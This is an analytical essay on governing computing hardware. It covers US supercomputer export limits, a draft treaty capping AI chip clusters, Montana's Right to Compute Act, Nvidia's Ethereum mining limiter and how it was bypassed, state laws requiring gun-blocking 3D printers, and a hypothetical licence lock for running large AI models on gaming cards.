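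Military risk had little influence on the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS. Defense Department officials told GAO that the limit reflected the market and what the administration believed it could control. A year earlier, the agency in charge of US nuclear weapons had concluded that computers with an effective speed of 10,000 MTOPS, one-nineteenth of the new limit, would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers.

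As the limit rose, the controls affected fewer sales. GAO's 1998 review, *Export Controls*, found that licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. The US government struggled to find out what happened to the computers after they were sold. In January 2002 it still had more than 700 checks to complete on how buyers in China were using them, because the Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit.

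### Linking ordinary machines

Buyers could also combine computers that were each below the limit. By 2000, people had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. GAO concluded that this made the control system "ineffective". Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

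Officials disagreed about how capable clusters were. In 2002 the State Department argued that clustering had made effective control impossible, but a Defense Department analysis had found that clusters could not match a single high-performance machine. GAO now gave more weight to the difficulties of clustering, and complained that a higher limit would let countries buy machines they had struggled to build.

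Both views can be right, because a cluster's rating adds up the speeds of its parts and leaves out the time they spend waiting for each other. A job that splits into independent pieces can use nearly all of the rated speed, while one whose pieces constantly exchange results may use little of it. AI training used to clearly be the second kind of job, but methods that exchange results rarely, such as the one behind Covenant-72B, have moved it closer to the first. Today's export rules rate individual chips, so they have the same weakness when buyers link many chips rated just below the limit.

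MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single computer's performance because it depended heavily on clock speed and ignored how long the processor took to fetch data from memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with a measure based on weighted teraflops, or trillions of floating-point operations a second.

Experts had suggested to GAO other ways to set the limit, such as counting processors or controlling only machines fast enough for the published list of the world's 500 most powerful computers. A limit tied to that list would rise automatically as computers got faster. This would suit a government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals, but it wouldn't help against a danger that stays the same, because a computer powerful enough for designing a weapon in 1995 is still powerful enough after it drops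 off the list.

### A treaty that caps unregistered clusters

Some proposals cap the size of clusters directly. An early example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drafts a global moratorium on dangerous AI development based on principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects AI far more capable than humans to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those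 between 10^22 and 10^24.

To make these limits enforceable, the draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of chips with a combined TPP above 253,184 or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the equivalent of 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together over any network. Under this definition, 38 RTX 5090 gaming cards in one building would count.

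The memory limit is meant to hinder secret training spread over many small sites. Even so, the 36 gaming cards that can hold a training copy of Covenant-72B would stay just under both limits. Linking them to other such groups would break the treaty, but inspectors would have to discover the connection.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move its covered clusters into declared facilities and register them. The register would list each cluster's location, its chips' types, quantities and serial numbers, and the links between them. Countries would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Private companies could keep their chips, and a large data centre could stay where it is. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory.

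Scher and colleagues chose a cap of 16 H100s partly because an unregistered cluster of that size would be impractical for a banned run, though it could reach the level that requires monitoring. Running at half their maximum speed on 8-bit numbers, the chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Together they cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the cap would affect few individuals. A lower cap would be safer, but Scher and colleagues expect even this one to be hard to enforce. They call their numbers best guesses.

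### How visible large training is

A model's weights can be copied in hours, but every additional chip has to be made in a factory. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so a government can start by counting the chips they produce. It can also use sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres.

Large clusters are also hard to hide because of their size and power draw. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. The table applies these judgements to three-month training runs, assuming that each H100 averages 40 per cent of its maximum 16-bit speed and draws 700 watts.

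| Operations in the run | H100s needed | Power for the chips | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 22 megawatts | probably fairly easy |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 2.2 megawatts | between fairly easy and unclear |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.22 megawatts | between unclear and quite difficult |

The argument that a run would be visible is therefore strong for a limit of 10^26 and weak for the draft treaty's own limit of 10^24. Someone willing to wait a year could do a run of that size with only about 80 chips, which fit in a few cabinets. At this scale the treaty has to depend on the register, whistleblowers and police work, which are most reliable in countries whose governments want to enforce it. If a government is hiding a cluster itself, other countries' intelligence services have to find it.

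### Science, business and ordinary owners

The same chips serve climate research, drug design and companies' everyday AI services. Scher and colleagues write that no clear line separates AI chips from others, so they count capacity instead. Their example of a covered cluster is three servers in one building, each with eight H100s. A university with three such servers in different departments would have to register them and might have to move them.

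Scher and colleagues reply that the treaty restricts how owners use their hardware more than what hardware they can own. Data centres could keep running existing models, and owners of small clusters could use their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. The coalition could also exempt work it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

This reply is convincing for a company that only runs models, but less so for one that trains them, because a training run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could examine the code and data. This requirement also brings back some of the problem that hardware rules were supposed to avoid, since somebody has to tell permitted training from forbidden training on a large registered cluster. However, inspectors with physical access can do this far more reliably than a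 checker on a stranger's laptop.

### When better methods lower the safe limit

The limit rose in the 1990s as computers improved, but a limit meant to prevent a fixed level of AI capability has to fall as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year, and they accept that the largest safe unmonitored cluster would shrink just as fast. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would fall to one in about two and a half years. At the sixfold rate estimated by Ho and colleagues, that would take just over a year and a half, and a single RTX 5090 would exceed the limit after about two years.

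Scher and colleagues don't want governments to monitor home computers, and doubt that they could. They instead propose banning research that makes AI training more efficient or advances AI towards superintelligence. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and they would verify the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They regret having to propose this, but argue that limiting chips alone would still let AI capabilities grow through better methods.

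The hardware rule therefore depends on a second rule that is much harder to enforce. Researchers can have an idea without owning a chip, and they can publish it anywhere. The count of skilled people also assumes that people do the research, though Scher and colleagues themselves warn that AI systems may automate it. If AI agents running on permitted hardware can find better training methods, interviewing researchers will not be enough.

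A government that only wants a delay doesn't need the research ban. It can set the hardware limit low enough to allow for the improvements in methods it expects during the delay. For example, if 16 H100s is the safe limit with today's methods, and methods improve threefold a year, a limit meant to last eighteen months would have to start at about three H100s.

### The power to refuse a licence

A government that decides who may own powerful computers could refuse them to its critics or favour its friends' companies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian governments could misuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. They propose narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because whoever builds a controllable superintelligence first, perhaps as few as one to ten people, could gain unrivalled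 power.

The comparison only works for readers who think superintelligence is likely and would concentrate power in that way. Anyone who doubts either will see only the drawbacks of the controls, with no benefit to offset them. The safeguards also protect countries better than individuals. A US veto can stop China from changing the rules for everyone, but a company in either country would need a law and a court to protect it from unfair enforcement by its own government.

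### Montana's right to compute

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects people's ability to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes". It requires any government restriction that infringes on the rights to property and free expression to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The governor signed it on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025).

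The act defines "computational resources" to include hardware, software, algorithms, networks and machine learning, so it applies to rules about programs as well as rules about hardware. Its list of government actions includes permits, so a licence requirement for large clusters would count as a government action. A US state that regulates an ordinary product usually has to show only that the rule has a reasonable basis, but under this act it would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work.

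The standard is high, but it still allows regulation. The act's examples of compelling interests include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and stopping nuisances caused by data centres. The list is open-ended, and the preamble notes industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computers may endanger public health and safety. A state with good evidence that large unregistered clusters were dangerous could therefore still defend a register. Because the act says "for lawful purposes", a legislature might try to avoid the test by making a particular use illegal, and the courts would have to decide whether it could.

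The act also requires companies that let certain AI systems control critical infrastructure, such as power plants, to have a risk management policy. A company may write the policy after it has started using the system. The bill's original title included a requirement for "shutdown capabilities", but the final version does not require them.

The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which argues for such laws, calls Montana the first jurisdiction in the world to enact one. Lawmakers in New Hampshire and Ohio proposed their own versions in 2025. New Hampshire's was a state constitutional amendment, which would be harder for a later legislature to repeal than Montana's statute.

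Montana's act binds only the state and its local governments, and it explicitly does not affect federal law. It could stop a Montana county from requiring permits for graphics processors, but US export controls would still apply there, as would a federal law implementing a treaty on chips.

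## Three rules judged step by step

To judge a rule on computing, a lawmaker can ask what it forbids, whom it has to stop and what those people could use instead. The lawmaker also needs to know whether a checker can recognise the forbidden activity, whether people can get around the lock, and what lawful use is lost. The answers differ greatly between Nvidia's 2021 limit on its own graphics cards, two 2026 state laws on 3D printers, and a hypothetical licence for running large AI models on gaming cards.

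### Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining

In early 2021 gamers struggled to buy graphics cards, partly because other people were buying them to mine Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Miners' computers raced to find a number that gave a low enough result when put through a fixed calculation called a hash, and the network paid the winner. A miner's income was roughly proportional to their hash rate, the number of guesses their computers made per second.

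Nvidia announced its response on 18 February 2021 in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*. The driver, the software that operates the graphics card, would detect the Ethereum calculation on the new RTX 3060 and cut the hash rate by about 50 per cent. IT Pro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* reports that Nvidia chose Ethereum because it was considered the most profitable currency to mine on graphics cards.

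Halving the speed hurts a miner far more than someone who wants one answer from an AI model. Suppose a card costs $330 and each day earns $6 from mining and uses 50 cents of electricity. It pays for itself in 60 days. At half the speed, it earns $3 a day, and if it uses the same amount of electricity, it takes 132 days to pay for itself.

The target was easy to recognise. The network accepted only the results of one exact calculation, so miners couldn't vary it as people can vary a model's weights. The calculation also uses memory in an unusual way. Each guess reads 64 blocks of 128 bytes, scattered through a file of several gigabytes, or 8,192 bytes in total. The RTX 3060 can move 360 GB a second, which allows about 44 million guesses. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* gives a normal speed of 40 to 45 million and a limited speed of 20 to 25 million.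 (Its evidence for the crack was a leaked picture and a Facebook group.)

The lock was a bigger worry, because AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* warned that one altered driver could remove the limit from every RTX 3060. Nvidia replied that the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another. Then Nvidia accidentally released a driver without the limiter, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). Nvidia introduced an improved version and, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022), extended the limit to more cards. NiceHash, a mining software company, bypassed the improved version in stages.

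| Date | Event | Share of full mining speed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | RTX 3060 goes on sale | about 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases a driver without the limiter | 100% on the RTX 3060 |
| May 2021 | Nvidia limits more cards | about 50% |
| August 2021 | NiceHash's first partial bypass | 70% |
| 7 May 2022 | NiceHash's full bypass | 100% on all but two limited models |
| 19 May 2022 | NiceHash's bypass for the last two | 90% |
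| 15 September 2022 | Ethereum ends mining | no longer relevant |

Miners also had substitutes from the start. Nvidia's older cards, its RTX 3090 and the cards of its competitor AMD had no limiter, and Nvidia sold separate mining cards without display outputs. The limiter blocked little lawful use, since games ran as before, but people who used their cards for both gaming and mining lost about half of their mining income.

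The limiter was eventually bypassed, but it worked reasonably well as a delay. The full bypass came a year after the improved version and only four months before Ethereum switched to a system without mining. It's harder to say whether the limiter got more cards to gamers. Card prices fell from the start of 2022, but so did the price of Ether, which made mining less attractive with or without a limiter.

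### 3D printers that refuse to print guns

A ghost gun is a homemade gun without a serial number, which makes it hard for police to trace. People can make the parts on a 3D printer, a machine that builds objects in thin layers, usually of plastic. California already bans unlicensed people from printing guns. In 2026, New York and then California passed laws meant to make the printers themselves block gun printing. Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* mentions similar efforts in Washington and Colorado.

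New York acted first, in May. New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) gives a working group of experts a year to recommend standards and the state nine more months to write rules. New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) bans the sale of printers without blocking technology, starting a year after that. If every stage takes its full time, the ban will begin around mid-2029. The ban also covers machines that carve objects out of solid material. But if the working group finds the technology isn't feasible, the state doesn't have to write rules, and no ban takes effect.

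California's governor signed AB 2047 on 26 September. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), its restrictions depend on whether ASTM International, an organisation that publishes technical standards, publishes one for blocking technology. From July 2027 the state's Department of Justice must check every three months whether it has. If a published standard shows the technology is feasible, the department has two years to set its own requirements. A sales ban follows a year later. If there is no standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking.

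Fabbaloo's *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision* calls a standard very unlikely, and without one the law would have no effect. However, the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) cites information given to committee staff indicating that ASTM would publish a standard a few months before September 2028. In that case the ban would start by about mid-2031.

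Both laws define blocking technology in nearly the same words. Before each job, an algorithm must check the file and determine that it would not produce a gun or certain gun parts. *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026) shows that the June version of California's bill was more specific. The algorithm had to detect designs commonly shared online and modified versions of them. The state had to set acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives, and it could not require the algorithm to catch every gun. The final law leaves such details to the department. Lawmakers also dropped a provision that made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make guns, and an exemption for printers sold only to engineering, aerospace and medical companies.

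Everytown for Gun Safety, the campaign group that sponsored California's bill, reports that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000 per cent between 2020 and 2024. California's police chiefs argue that a printer that blocks the job can prevent a gun from being made, while prosecution usually comes after someone has made it and perhaps used it. Everytown's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) lists recent cases, including 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose.

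Not all of the evidence is about printing. The bill's author cited a raid in Santa Rosa that found three printers and 167 guns, but 150 of the guns had obliterated serial numbers, so most presumably came from a factory. Lieb (2026) reports in *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns* that police nationwide sent federal authorities reports of nearly 27,500 privately made guns from crimes in 2023, up from about 1,600 six years earlier. The federal report doesn't give the number made with printers. In California, police recovered 23 per cent fewer ghost guns in 2023 than in 2021.

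Opponents doubt that the technology can work. NRA-ILA's *California* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, says that printing professionals think nobody can build it. That is an overstatement, since an employee of Physna, which sells shape-search software, told Lieb that the method is mature and already in use, though Physna would benefit from the laws. Weinberg (2026) is a more persuasive critic because he accepts gun control as legitimate. He oversaw trust and safety at a large 3D printing service, where he worked on recognising gun parts, and he still concludes that compulsory screening doesn't work. Even Bill Decker, whose Association of 3D Printing supports both laws, told Lieb that "it's not going to work".

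A coalition of technology and civil rights groups told the committee that the algorithms would block too much and too little. A pipe can look like a gun barrel, and people can change a design until the software no longer recognises it. If one print job in 10,000 were a gun part and the software correctly classified 99 per cent of gun parts and 99 per cent of other jobs, about 99 in 100 refusals would be wrong, as in the earlier example of a million machines. A wrong refusal is less serious than a wrong inspection, but California's law gives the user no way to appeal against it.

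The coalition also argues that printers have too little computing power to search a large library of designs, so manufacturers would have to send every customer's files, including designs for medical devices and unreleased products, to their own servers.

### How judging a shape differs from judging a program

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group in the coalition, describes the printing process in *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026). A program called a slicer cuts a design into layers and converts them into movements, which the printer carries out without any record of the whole object.

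Many different files can therefore produce the same object, just as many sets of weights can produce the same model. In both cases, a list of forbidden files is easy to evade. 3D Printing Journal's *Six levels of 3D printer security against 3D-printed guns* compares matching designs against a database to antivirus software that recognises known viruses by their signatures. Such matching blocks known designs but is less effective against modified ones.

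A 3D print job is normally a finite list of movements, so a checker can always work out what shape it will produce, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this. A gun part also has to fit the rest of the gun, which limits how much a designer can change it. Programs can vary more, since two that do the same thing may have no text in common.

In another way, shapes are harder to judge than programs. A program's text and input determine what it computes, even if no checker can always work it out, but an object's shape doesn't determine how people use it. The same plastic tube could carry water or form part of a gun, so software that measured every shape perfectly would still make mistakes about guns.

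Banknotes are much easier to block than guns, because gun designers have much more freedom to change their designs. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, describes how Adobe Photoshop recognises specific patterns on banknotes and stops users from editing or printing them. A forger can't leave out the pattern without spoiling the forgery, just as a miner couldn't change Ethereum's calculation without losing the payment.

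Neither law currently requires any printer to block a design, and a blocker would also be easy to get around. Neither law makes people replace the printers they own, and Lieb reports that there are already more than 3 million worldwide. People can also buy a printer in another state or build one from common parts. A blocker might still stop a teenager who downloads a well-known design and sends it to a new printer, but it would do little against a trafficker, who has good reason to find another machine. Whether it would be worth the burden on everyone else depends on how many printed guns come from casual users, which the published figures don't show.

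### A licence for large models on gaming cards

Suppose a law required new consumer graphics cards to block any AI model with more than 20 billion weights unless the owner had a signed licence.

The law would have to say which weights count. Gemma 4 26B has 25 billion weights but uses only 3.8 billion for each token, so the rule covers it if all weights count and exempts it if only those used for each token do. Size is also a poor measure of danger, because small models keep improving. If the best models that fit on a gaming card continue to trail the frontier by about a year, a fixed limit will allow more capability each year.

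A model would be much harder to recognise than Ethereum mining. A card receives instructions to multiply tables of numbers, and a program can send it the weights a portion at a time. The card's software would have to add up these portions and distinguish them from data for a film scene or a climate simulation. No outside network forces everyone to use the same calculation, as Ethereum's does, and Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is always right. The lock would also face stronger attackers than Nvidia's limiter did, because AI models can now help find its flaws.

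Even with a perfect checker and lock, the limit would be hard to set. At half a byte per weight, a card with 32 GB of memory holds at most 64 billion weights. Larger models have to keep some of their weights in the computer's ordinary memory, so the card speeds them up less. A high limit would therefore restrict models that gaming cards already handle badly, while a low one would restrict models that other machines can run well enough.

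The table shows how this would affect a hobbyist with a model of 32 billion weights, all active and each stored in half a byte. The speeds are upper limits from the four-step estimate.

| Machine | Tokens a second | 500-token answer | 100,000-token agent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 110 | 5 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Laptop with Apple's M4 Max chip | 34 | 15 seconds | 49 minutes |
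| Ordinary laptop | 5 | 1.7 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| 2016 server | 4.3 | 1.9 minutes | 6.5 hours |

The M4 Max has its graphics processor built into the main chip, so a rule on graphics cards would not cover it. The hobbyist could keep asking questions on any of these machines, and even Kimi K3 runs on a laptop for someone willing to wait overnight. The rule would hinder long agent tasks more, and fine-tuning most of all. Training an adapter for this model on 10 million tokens takes under four hours on the gaming card but about six weeks on the older 18-core server.

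The rule therefore fails if it is meant to keep the model's answers from the hobbyist, and it harms lawful users. For example, a clinic that runs a model on its own card so that patients' records never leave the building would have to apply for a licence, accept slower answers or send the records to a cloud company.

If a company has a million users and each asks for ten 500-token answers a day, it has to generate 5 billion tokens a day, or about 58,000 a second. At 64 billion operations per token, that takes 3.7 × 10^15 operations a second, not counting prompts or busy hours. About 37 gaming cards, with a combined launch price of $74,000, could sustain this. If the cards blocked this work, the company would need 11,000 of the older servers.

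In practice the company would buy data-centre chips, which the rule doesn't cover. Ten H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed would be enough, and they would cost about $310,000 at 2025 prices. The refusal would make the service more expensive but wouldn't prevent it. A law that required a licence for the service itself, whatever chips it used, could work well because a company this size has an address, employees and customers who can report it, and inspectors could examine its records and machines. The lock on gaming cards would add almost nothing to such a law.

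A state could overcome the lock in several ways. Suppose it can't import data-centre chips and wants to train a model that takes 10^26 operations. By the earlier estimate, it would need more than 80,000 gaming cards for a year. If removing the lock took an hour's work on each card, unlocking them all would take about 40 person-years, and that labour would cost little compared with the $160 million for the cards. A flaw in the software might let one team unlock them all.

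The state could also use Intel server processors with built-in multiplication units instead of graphics cards. Running at a fifth of their maximum speed, about 160,000 of them would finish the job in a year. At $10,000 each, they would cost $1.6 billion, which a large state could pay. A model that took 10^24 operations would need only 1,600 processors, costing $16 million. If the state had written the rule itself, it could also give itself a licence.

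A card that blocks certain computations would therefore hinder a state only slightly, if at all. Other governments would have a better chance of slowing that state down by counting chips as they leave the factory and capping the size of clusters. The count would have to include server processors.
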